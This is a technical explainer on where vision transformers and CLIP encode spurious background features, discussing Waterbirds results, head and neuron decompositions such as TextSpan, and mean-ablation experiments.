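# Where vision transformers and CLIP carry spurious features

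## Spurious features, vision transformers and what it means to locate a feature

An image classifier learns whatever features correlate with the label in its training images, whether they belong to the thing being classified, like a duck's bill, or only accompany it, like the pond behind the duck. A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so a model that relies on it makes errors when the correlation breaks. A *core feature* belongs to the thing being classified and stays predictive without the spurious correlation. The distinction depends on the task, so the pond would be a core feature if the model were classifying the scene instead of the bird.

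Counting errors is enough to show that a model relies on a spurious feature, but finding where the feature is inside the network is harder. An engineer who knew the location might be able to remove the feature there without retraining the whole model. Studies that try to locate spurious features mostly examine vision transformers or contrastive image-text models such as CLIP. They disagree about where the features are, partly because they use "localisation" for several different measurements.

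### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the work uses one artificial dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of labelled photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled waterbirds, and all other species are labelled landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

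Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, just over 1%. On data with that mix, a model could misclassify the entire group and lose only about one point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where it does worst. The test set divides each class equally between the two backgrounds so the rare groups are large enough to measure.

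Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, which scans the image with small learned filters. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with groups weighted as in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It had apparently memorised those exceptions and learned too little about waterbirds to recognise new ones in a forest.

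### How a vision transformer works

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *vision transformer* (ViT), which applies the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with few changes. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest standard model, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also places one extra vector, the *class token*, before the patch vectors. This token starts out the same for every image. The classifier uses only the token's final state, so anything in the image can affect the answer only through that vector.

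The vectors, or tokens, pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over all tokens, averages their contents by those weights, and adds the result to the token after a further linear map. An *attention map* displays the weights, usually those from the class token to the patches. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. In the notation of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, layer $\ell$ computes

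$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell,$$

where $z_\ell$ stands for the tokens after that layer, MSA for all its heads together and LN for a rescaling step. Both parts add their output to what they received. Written out over all $L$ layers, this gives

$$z_L = z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)).$$

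This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Because the final class token is a sum, a researcher can split it into one term for each head and each MLP and examine what each term contributes.

The Base model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the Large model has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and the Huge model has 32 layers with 16 heads each. Layer 10 is therefore near the end of Base but before the middle of Large. Papers also differ in whether they count layers from 0 or 1. *Relative depth*, a layer's position as a fraction of all layers, makes layer positions comparable across models. Layer 10 is at 0.83 in Base and 0.42 in Large.

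*What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) generated images that strongly activate single units. The images showed edges and textures for units in early layers and whole objects for units in late ones. Each patch token also kept representing its own part of the image until nearly the last layer. One unit in layer 5 of 12 (relative depth 0.42) responded to the gravel around a lizard but hardly at all to the lizard, so object and background can still be represented separately at that depth.

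They then ran a ViT-B/16 (Base size, 16-pixel patches) with the class token connected to the patches only in layer 12, the last layer. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 84.20% to 78.61%. Most of what the classifier needs can therefore reach the class token in that one layer. This makes features harder to locate, because the layer that delivers information to the output may not be the layer that computed it.

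### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP matches images with text and has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder ends in a linear map into a shared space. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ matching pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Systems trained this way are called *contrastive image-text models*.

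To classify a picture, the user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and encodes it. With $v$ for the image vector, $t_c$ for the text vector of class $c$ and $\tau$ for a learned scaling factor, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c) = \frac{\exp(\cos(v, t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\cos(v, t_{c'})/\tau)}.$$

Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the model has not been trained on the task. Radford and colleagues point out that the text vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier. With only two classes, waterbird and landbird, the prediction depends only on how far the image vector points along the difference between the two normalised text vectors. A background feature can be strongly present in $v$ without affecting the prediction, provided it lies at right angles to that difference.

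CLIP's image encoder need not be a transformer. The original release had three ViTs and five ResNets. The ResNets use attention only in a final pooling step, so a method that examines attention heads layer by layer does not apply to them.

The training objective does not separate an object from its surroundings. A caption may well mention the lake along with the duck, so an encoder that represents both will match more captions to their images.

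### Evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds

On Waterbirds, CLIP fails in much the same way as the ResNet-50, although it never trained on the dataset. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder zero-shot and found 74.5% average accuracy and 51.3% on the worst group, where guessing between the two labels would give 50%. SigLIP 2, a newer contrastive model with a different loss function, did no better, at 72.4% and 50.9%.

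Accuracy by group suggests that a low worst-group score comes from the background rather than a general lean towards one label. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested a CLIP model they had trained on a zero-shot version of the task with three possible answers. It recognised 80.2% of waterbirds on water but 48.1% on land, and 71.7% of landbirds on land but 38.8% on water. The wrong background lowered accuracy by 32 to 33 points in both classes, and they report similar trends for OpenAI's released model.

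Removing the background is a more direct test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to isolate each object before encoding it, and accuracy on Waterbirds rose to nearly 100%. The result depends on the procedure picking out the right object, which they say is still difficult.

These experiments all use cut-out birds and a handful of labels. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) covers a wider range of objects with a dataset called COVAR. The researchers took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to redraw every photograph against 20 backgrounds, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. On the resulting 33,000 images, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, scored 23.78 points lower on average than on the original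 photographs. The loss varied widely by class. Matching the results to the paper's class list gives little or no decline for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, and a drop of more than 50 points for alligator lizards and slugs.

Agarwal and colleagues warn against blaming the background for the whole drop. They group similar patches, block attention to one group at a time in every layer, and measure how far the match between image and label falls. They class an error as background-driven if the patches that support the wrong label lie mostly outside the object. For the same CLIP model, 15.6% of errors on the redrawn images were background-driven, while 43.7% were confusions between look-alikes such as the chimpanzee and the siamang, another ape. The background-driven share rose to 33.9% when they made the object smaller.

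They also applied the method to CounterAnimals, an older benchmark that contrasts animals in common settings with animals in uncommon ones. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses CounterAnimals, gives polar bears on grass as an example. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background-driven share was almost the same in both (6.23% and 7.26%).

However, the method probably undercounts errors caused by backgrounds, because it registers a background only where it supports the wrong answer. If CLIP recognises a bird partly by the water around it, for example, removing the water might make it mistake the bird for a similar species. The patches that support the mistake would then lie on the bird, and the method would attribute the error to look-alikes, although the change of background caused it. The 23.78-point figure, on the other hand, may be too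 high, since an editing model that redraws a picture can also alter the animal in it. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists.

Zaazou and Thomas also looked at the image vector itself. They encoded an object alone, a background alone and the two combined, for 300,000 combinations, and compared the vector of the combined picture with the sum of the other two. For ViT-B/16 encoders the average cosine similarity was 0.82 in CLIP and 0.91 in SigLIP 2, against 0.72 in a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. A CLIP model with a convolutional encoder scored 0.79. To a fair approximation, then,

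$$v \approx v_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{background}},$$

and the background adds its own term to the match with every label. Some caution is due here, because CLIP's image vectors all occupy a narrow cone, which by itself pushes such similarities up. Still, the background clearly survives as far as the output, and the remaining problem is to say which parts of the encoder put it there.

### Four questions under one name

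Suppose a 12-layer CLIP encoder is given an image of a mallard pasted in front of a bamboo forest, and its output leads to the answer "landbird". Papers on localisation address at least four different questions about where the bamboo is in the network. The findings in this example are invented, but they could all be true of the same network.

The usual way to test whether a feature can be read from a layer is to train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier, on the layer's activations. A probe might tell forest from water at layer 3 (relative depth 0.25) and at every later layer. But it could do so equally well in a model that names the mallard correctly, because a probe detects whether information is present, not whether the model uses it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) raise this objection to earlier studies of this kind, which do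 not attribute any loss of accuracy to particular layers.

*Does a head attend to it?* In layer 8 (0.67), one head may place nearly all its weight on the bamboo patches. The attention map shows where the head gathers information, but not what the head writes into the residual stream or whether the answer depends on it. The map can also mislead about the source, because by layer 8 a patch on the bird may contain information from neighbouring patches.

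Agarwal and colleagues measured how poorly attention weights identify the pixels CLIP relies on. They ranked the pixels of ImageNet pictures by importance, deleted the top-ranked ones step by step, and summarised CLIP's accuracy during the deletions in a single score, which is lower when the ranking finds the pixels that matter. Raw attention scored 0.383, and their own method, which blocks patches, scored 0.181.

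*Ablation* tests whether removing a component changes the model's answer. The component can be a layer, a head, a single neuron, or a feature from a *sparse autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many, and these features are often easier to interpret than neurons. Suppose that removing one head in layer 11 (0.92) changes the answer from "landbird" to "waterbird". This is much stronger evidence than a probe or a map can give, because the experimenter has changed the model and seen the answer change. To support a claim about the shortcut in general, the experimenter would need to find the same effect over many images and check that the head does not also carry core features.

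"Removing" a component can mean *zero ablation*, which replaces its output with zeros, or *mean ablation*, which substitutes its average output over a dataset. If the output normally has a large constant part, zero ablation gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training, and the damage may have little to do with bamboo. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and deletes only what varies from image to image. Its result depends on the dataset, because an average over forest pictures alone would restore much of the information about the forest.

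A component also affects the output by two routes. Its *direct effect* is what it adds to the final output itself, and its *indirect effect* comes through later layers that use what it wrote. Imagine a head in layer 4 (0.33) that marks certain patches as bamboo and writes nothing to the class token. Its direct effect is zero because the output comes from the class token alone, but the layer-11 head may depend entirely on those marks. If the experimenter ablates the early head and reruns the rest of the network, the change in the answer includes both effects. Later layers may also compensate for the loss, so a small change does not prove that the head contributed nothing.

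Measuring only direct effects tends to favour late layers. The experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues suggests a reason. If the class token can collect most of its information in the last layer, the last layers will appear to supply the background even where earlier layers detected it.

*Did training on biased data change this layer in a way that causes errors?* To answer this, Tsoy and Konstantinov retrain parts of a network on clean or biased data and compare the error rates on clean test images. The answer is a difference between error rates over a whole test set, so it can't be found from the mallard alone. The experiment might show that most of the added error comes from the first four layers, even though removing a head in layer 11 corrects the prediction for the mallard. It also requires a clean counterpart to the biased training data. Researchers can make one for Waterbirds by pasting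 the same birds onto random backgrounds, but making one for 400 million captioned pictures from the internet would be very hard.

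## Removing background heads from CLIP

Much of the work on locating the background inside CLIP builds on *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023). The researchers split CLIP's image vector into one contribution per attention head, described each head's contribution in words, and removed the heads whose descriptions were about places. In a Large model, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.7% to 72.9% without retraining. The result is good evidence about which heads carry background information to the output, but much weaker evidence about where the network first detects a lake or a forest.

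### Splitting the image vector into heads and patches

CLIP's image vector $v$ is the final class token multiplied by a learned matrix $P$. Multiplication by a matrix preserves sums, so the residual stream's sum over layers carries over to $v$:

$$v = P[z_0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MSA}_\ell]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P[\mathrm{MLP}_\ell]_{\text{cls}}.$$

The subscript "cls" selects what each part of a layer adds to the class token, so each term is the direct effect of that part.

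The attention terms split further, by head and by token. Let $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$, with $i=0$ for the class token and $i=1,\dots,N$ for the patches, and let $W^{\ell,h}$ be the head's linear map. Then

$$[\mathrm{MSA}_\ell]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h} z_{\ell-1,i}.$$

Multiplying by $P$ gives the smallest unit of the decomposition, the contribution of one token through one head in one layer:

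$$c_{i,\ell,h} = \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, P\, W^{\ell,h} z_{\ell-1,i}.$$

In a Large model with 14-pixel patches (ViT-L/14), an image 224 pixels wide gives 257 tokens, so the attention terms consist of 24 layers × 16 heads × 257 tokens = 98,688 such vectors. Summing them over all tokens gives the contribution of a head, $c_{\text{head}}^{\ell,h}$, and summing them over all layers and heads gives the contribution of a patch.

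Many CLIP models rescale the class token before applying $P$. The size of the rescaling depends on the whole token, which would prevent the output from being split into a sum of separate contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues record the token's mean and spread for each image and treat them as fixed numbers, which makes the rescaling linear and keeps the split exact for that image.

All these vectors lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so a researcher can compare any of them with a caption. For Waterbirds, let $d$ be the text vector for "waterbird" minus the one for "landbird", both normalised. The model's answer depends on the sign of

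$$s = \langle v, d\rangle = \sum_{\ell,h} \langle c_{\text{head}}^{\ell,h}, d\rangle + \text{(MLP terms and starting token)},$$

with a positive $s$ meaning "waterbird". Each head thus casts a number for or against each label, and the numbers add up to the answer.

Gandelsman and colleagues used the patch terms to check whether the decomposition picks out the right parts of a picture. They marked the patches whose contributions best matched the pictured object's name and compared them with annotated outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images. The marked area agreed with the outlines on 75.2% of pixels, against 65.7% for raw attention weights and 70.3% for the best of the other methods they tried.

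### Direct effects come from the last attention layers

The researchers used three models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP: ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. To measure direct effects, they ran each network normally, then replaced chosen terms in the final sum with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. Because they changed only this sum, every layer still received its usual input.

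Replacing all the MLP terms at once lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 70.22% to 67.04% in ViT-B/16, from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14 and from 77.95% to 76.30% in ViT-H/14. Then replacing the attention terms cumulatively, starting from the first layer, hardly changed accuracy until the last four layers, where accuracy dropped sharply.

| Model | Layers | Last four layers, counted from 1 | Relative depth |
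|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 9–12 | 0.75–1.00 |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 21–24 | 0.88–1.00 |
| ViT-H/14 | 32 | 29–32 | 0.91–1.00 |

The four layers with large direct effects make up a smaller share of deeper models, falling from a third of the Base model to an eighth of the Huge one.

In another ablation, replacing everything the heads took from the class token itself lowered accuracy by about one point in each model. Nearly all of the useful content therefore comes from the patch tokens.

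### Describing heads with TextSpan

A head's contribution differs from image to image. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues designed, searches for a short list of sentences that accounts for these differences. Let $c_1,\dots,c_K$ be one head's contributions for $K$ images and $\bar c$ their average. For a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$, the explained variance is

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - \bar c)\big\|^2,$$

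where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that some combination of the sentences' text vectors can reproduce. No formula gives the best set directly, so the algorithm adds one sentence at a time:

1. Encode every candidate sentence with CLIP's text encoder and keep the part of its vector that lies in the space spanned by the head's contributions.
2. Take the dot product of each sentence vector with each of the $K$ contributions, and compute how much it varies over the images.
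3. Choose the sentence with the largest variance.
4. Subtract the direction of the chosen sentence from all contributions and all sentence vectors.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list has the desired length.

Step 4 keeps the list from filling up with paraphrases. For example, once the algorithm has chosen a sentence about yellow pictures, another sentence with nearly the same vector explains almost nothing more.

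The researchers collected candidate sentences by asking ChatGPT for general descriptions of images. After looking at the first results, they asked for more sentences of certain kinds, such as colours and letters, until they had 3,498. With 60 sentences per head, the lists captured most of what the late layers of ViT-L/14 contribute. When the researchers reduced each of the 64 late heads to the part its list could express and replaced everything else in the model with its average, ImageNet accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. Lists built from common English words or random vectors did worse at every list length tried.

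A person then reads each list and names the property its sentences share. The paper counts layers from 0, so its layer 22 is the 23rd of 24 (relative depth 0.96). The list for head 1 in that layer begins with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", and the researchers labelled the head "shapes". The list for head 2 includes "Urban park greenery", "Urban subway station" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", so they labelled it "locations". They labelled head 11 in layer 21 (0.92) "geo-locations" because its list contains places such as the Arizona desert, Alberta and Cyprus. Other heads have lists about counting, colours or letters.

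Many lists have no such theme. The list for head 4 in layer 22 includes dogs, toddlers, a waterfront, sports action and a baby. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that several heads may have a role only in combination.

Even a coherent list can fit more than one label. The list for head 5 in layer 23 (1.00) contains tree branches, flowing water, a meadow, a plume of smoke and spring blossom, which readers might label either "location" or "nature". The choice matters for Waterbirds, where the backgrounds are water and forest.

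Later researchers have tried to automate the step in which a person reads the lists. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, use TextSpan as a baseline and object that summarising its lists takes extensive manual work and is often inconclusive. In *Pruning the Paradox* (2025), ChatGPT labels the heads after seeing five examples labelled by hand. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) divides the heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 into 4,096 smaller directions and uses a language model to rate how strongly each one concerns background or location. It also criticises the original pool of sentences as too small and too focused on whole scenes to capture fine-grained attributes. Automatic labelling makes the choice of heads easier to repeat, but the labels still need testing by ablation.

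### An invented example

Suppose the model sees a waterbird on land, and its score has only three parts. A bird head adds +0.5 to the waterbird-minus-landbird score, a background head adds −0.8, and everything else adds +0.1. The total is negative, so the model answers "landbird":

$$0.5 - 0.8 + 0.1 = -0.2.$$

If the background head's contribution averages 0 over many images, replacing its contribution to this image's total with that average makes the total $0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = +0.6$, and the answer is right.

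The same edit can also make a correct prediction wrong. For example, if a waterbird on water is hard to make out, the bird head might add −0.3, the background head +0.8 and the rest +0.1. The model is right before the edit, with a score of +0.6, but only because it relies on the water, so removing the background head lowers the score to −0.2 and makes it wrong.

Mean ablation adds the same average to every image's score, so it can push all answers towards one label as well as delete the background signal. If the average were −0.7 instead of 0, perhaps because most of the images used to compute it showed forest, the waterbird on land would score $0.5 - 0.7 + 0.1 = -0.1$ and the model would still get it wrong.

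### Results on Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues ablated all heads they had labelled "geolocation" or "image-location" and changed nothing else in the model. They don't give the layer and head numbers, so a reader can't tell whether they included ambiguous heads such as the one with the meadow. They describe the edit as mean ablation in the main text but as zeroing in an appendix. This discrepancy may not matter much, since Yeo and colleagues found no difference between the two methods in their experiments on CLIP heads.

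The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the removal. The last row is a control in which the researchers removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
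| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| All images | 76.7 → 83.8 | 73.1 → 84.2 | 77.0 → 84.1 |
| Worst group | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Worst group, random heads removed | 45.6 → 52.3 | 47.7 → 57.7 | 37.2 → 37.0 |

The gain from removing background heads is not all due to choosing the right heads. In ViT-L/14, removing random heads as a control raised worst-group accuracy by 10.0 points, compared with 25.2 for the chosen heads. In ViT-B/16, the control raised it by 6.7 points, more than half of the 11.9 gained by removing the chosen heads. Ten random heads may include some that carry background. Removing them may also just shift the balance between the two labels. The worst group in ViT-L/14 is landbirds on water, so anything that makes the model answer "landbird" more often will raise accuracy on that group and lower it on waterbirds.

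The accuracies by group are better evidence, because a shift in balance between the classes would help one class and hurt the other. In all three models, removing the location heads improved accuracy on both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Accuracy on waterbirds on water fell in every model, as one would expect if some of those answers had depended on the water. This pattern fits the removal of a background signal much better than it fits a general change in the model's preferences.

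The gap between a class's accuracy on its usual background and its accuracy on the other one summarizes the background's influence. In ViT-L/14, removing the background heads reduced the gap from 26.9 to 14.3 points for waterbirds and from 47.1 to 22.0 for landbirds, so roughly half of the influence remained. In ViT-B/16, the gap vanished for waterbirds but only fell from 50.5 to 36.8 points for landbirds. Some background information must reach the output by other routes, perhaps through heads with mixed descriptions or heads that carry bird and background together.

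ViT-H/14 improved least on the worst group, and the background is only part of the reason. It recognised 69.8% of waterbirds on water but 96.4% of landbirds on land, and it is biased towards "landbird" whatever the background. After the removal, the gap between its accuracy for waterbirds on water and on land shrank from 32.6 to 19.0 points, but its average accuracy over the two groups stayed near 53%. Worst-group accuracy reflects both the background's influence and this kind of bias, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean that the ablation missed the background heads.

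The overall accuracies published for ViT-B/16 are doubtful. The test set splits each class equally between the two backgrounds, so overall accuracy must lie between the averages for the two classes. Before removing the heads, those averages are about 71% and 75%, but the published overall accuracy is 76.7%. After removing them, the averages are about 76% and 81%, but the published figure is 83.8%. The group accuracies are safer to use because they agree with the worst-group figures published separately.

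### What direct effects leave open

The experiment supports the causal claim that making certain late heads contribute only a constant reduces CLIP's reliance on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues conclude more broadly from their layer ablations that CLIP constructs the image representation mainly in its late attention layers. That wording goes further than the evidence, because the ablations measure only what each layer adds to the final sum.

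Analysing a head's direct effect cannot show which layer first computed the background feature that the head copies. In one hypothetical network, an MLP in layer 3 detects forest and adds a forest feature to the forest patch tokens. The feature stays in the residual stream until a head in layer 23 copies it to the class token. In a second network, the feature first appears in layer 22, and the same head copies it. If the patch tokens that reach the head are identical in both networks, all its contributions $c_{i,\ell,h}$ are identical too. TextSpan would then produce the same description for the head, and removing it would correct the same images.

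According to the formula for $c_{i,\ell,h}$, a head only chooses the attention weights, multiplies each token by a fixed matrix, and adds up the results. That multiplication can't turn a pattern of green and brown into "forest" unless the patch token already represents forest in a form that a linear map can extract. Since the late heads take nearly everything from patch tokens, much of the recognition probably happens earlier in the network.

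The cumulative ablation is consistent with this, because early attention layers could contribute little to the output directly and still be needed by the layers that contribute more.

Gandelsman and colleagues list the restriction to direct effects as a limitation, and suggest studying how information flows from early layers to deeper ones. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* adapts the decomposition to other vision transformers, where the same limitation applies.

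### Tracing the late heads back to neurons

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, studies neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs. Neurons add almost nothing to the output directly, and removing one and rerunning the network reveals little, because other neurons represent the same thing and compensate. The researchers therefore measured each neuron's *second-order effect*, which is what it contributes to the output through later attention heads.

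A neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ has an activation $p_i^n$ on each token $i$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $w^n$ to the token. Later heads collect this addition along with everything else in the token. The second-order effect is the sum over all these heads:

$$\phi^n = \sum_{\ell'=\ell+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} p_i^n\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}\; P\,W^{\ell',h} w^n.$$

In the two-network example, this quantity could capture the contribution of the layer-3 neurons that marked the forest, because it includes their effect through the head in layer 23.

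The main experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. One layer at a time, the researchers replaced the second-order effects of all neurons with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images. ImageNet accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, counted from 0 (relative depth 0.75 to 0.92). The attention layers with the largest direct effects are 9 to 11 (0.83 to 1.00), so the most influential neurons lie just before the heads that pass on their output. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

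Removing the second-order effects of the neurons in layer 9 (0.83) left an accuracy of 29.6%, whereas ablating the same neurons' outputs and letting later layers respond left 52.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to compensation by later layers, which they call self-repair.

Each neuron's second-order effect is large for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's shared space approximates it well. The researchers could therefore describe neurons with text, much as they had described heads. Many neurons combine unrelated concepts; for example, one pushes the image vector towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

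Such overlaps can cause the classifier to make errors, and the researchers used them to do so deliberately. For pairs of classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that mattered most for distinguishing the two and collected the words most strongly tied to those neurons. A language model wrote scenes that combined these words with one of the classes, and an image generator drew them. Out of 100 pictures of dogs, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer over three runs, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For the other four pairs, the method succeeded 5.3 to 8.0 times in 100, compared with at most 1.3 for random neurons.

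These misleading words are not quite spurious features, because a word may share a neuron with "deer" even if the thing it names never appears with deer in a training picture. The experiment connects neurons at a particular depth to actual errors, but it covers everyday object classes and does not examine the water or forest behind a bird.

Second-order effects also favour late layers, for much the same reason as direct effects do. The formula tracks a neuron's output through one attention head, then directly to the final sum. If a neuron in layer 2 recognises leaves, and a neuron in layer 6 uses that to recognise forest, the formula does not count this route in the layer-2 neuron's effect. It also omits any influence a neuron has on which patches a head attends to. Gandelsman and colleagues say they did not analyse interactions between neurons or effects on attention patterns. The concentration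 at 0.75 to 0.92 in ViT-B/32 therefore identifies the neurons that supply the late heads most directly, but the network may have recognised the scene much earlier.

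## Background heads in vision transformers trained without captions

Background components evidently develop without captions too, so captions, which often name a picture's setting, may not be the only reason CLIP has background heads. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), by Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, describes a similar experiment on five networks that learned from class labels or from images alone. In all five, removing ten late components tied to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with gains of 1.1 to 11.1 points. In some of these networks, however, these ten components carry only a small part of the background's influence.

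Three of the five networks, DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, are standard ViT-Base models. DeiT learned from ImageNet labels. DINO learned from ImageNet photographs without labels, by matching its outputs for different crops of the same photograph, and DINOv2 learned without labels from a larger collection. The other two, Swin and MaxViT, learned from ImageNet labels but arrange attention differently. In Swin, a token attends only to tokens in the same window of the image, while MaxViT combines two restricted kinds of attention with convolutional layers.

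### Splitting other networks into components

Gandelsman and colleagues could write CLIP's image vector as a sum because its residual stream is a running total. Swin and MaxViT also merge or pool tokens between layers, so each design would need its own formula. Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote an algorithm, RepDecompose, that derives the sum from the *computation graph*, the software's record of the operations a network performs. The algorithm follows the graph backwards from the output, applying each linear operation to every term separately and stopping at nonlinear operations. This gives one vector $c_i$ for each attention head and each MLP, and these vectors add up to the output $z$. The algorithm does not split MaxViT's convolutional blocks into smaller parts. As in the CLIP experiments, each vector contains only the component's direct effect.

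### Describing components with CLIP's text encoder

A vector from DeiT does not lie in the same space as any caption. The researchers therefore trained a linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the mapped components add up to something close to CLIP's vector $v$ for the same picture. Their method, CompAlign, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, v\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \big\| f_i^{\top} f_i - I \big\|_F .$$

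The first term measures the mismatch with CLIP, and the second penalises maps that stretch some directions more than others. Without the second term, a map could make a head's description wrong by shrinking the direction in which the head varies most, perhaps shape, and enlarging one in which it hardly varies, perhaps texture.

The researchers checked the maps on DeiT, whose own classifier has a vector for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ran TextSpan on those vectors to get ten class names per component without using CLIP, then repeated the procedure after mapping the components into CLIP's space. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% with a single map for all components. Two random lists of ten would agree on about 1%, so the maps preserve part of each component's role. But most names changed, even if some of the new ones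 were close in meaning.

To score a component for a property, the researchers first list examples of the property. For location they used "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". Let $b_1,\dots,b_k$ be perpendicular directions spanning the text vectors of these words. The score of component $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{corr}\Big(\langle f_i(c_i), b_j\rangle,\; \Big\langle \sum_m f_m(c_m), b_j\Big\rangle\Big),$$

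where the correlation runs over the ImageNet validation images. A component scores high if its contribution rises and falls with the location content of the whole output. A correlation ignores size, however, so a component can score high while adding very little.

### Removing ten location components

The researchers first rebuilt Waterbirds to exclude background photographs that already contained birds. For each model, they then chose the ten components most strongly associated with location but not with the class "bird", and replaced each component's contribution with its average over the dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this replacement, with a CLIP ViT-B/16 for comparison. The average accuracy weights all four groups equally.

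| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 98.5 → 97.1 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 78.7 → 88.6 | 99.1 → 98.0 | 73.3 → 81.5 | 87.4 → 91.3 |
| DINO | 98.5 → 94.4 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 83.2 → 94.3 | 98.2 → 95.6 | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv2 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 96.7 → 98.1 | 97.1 → 97.8 | 100.0 → 99.7 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 |
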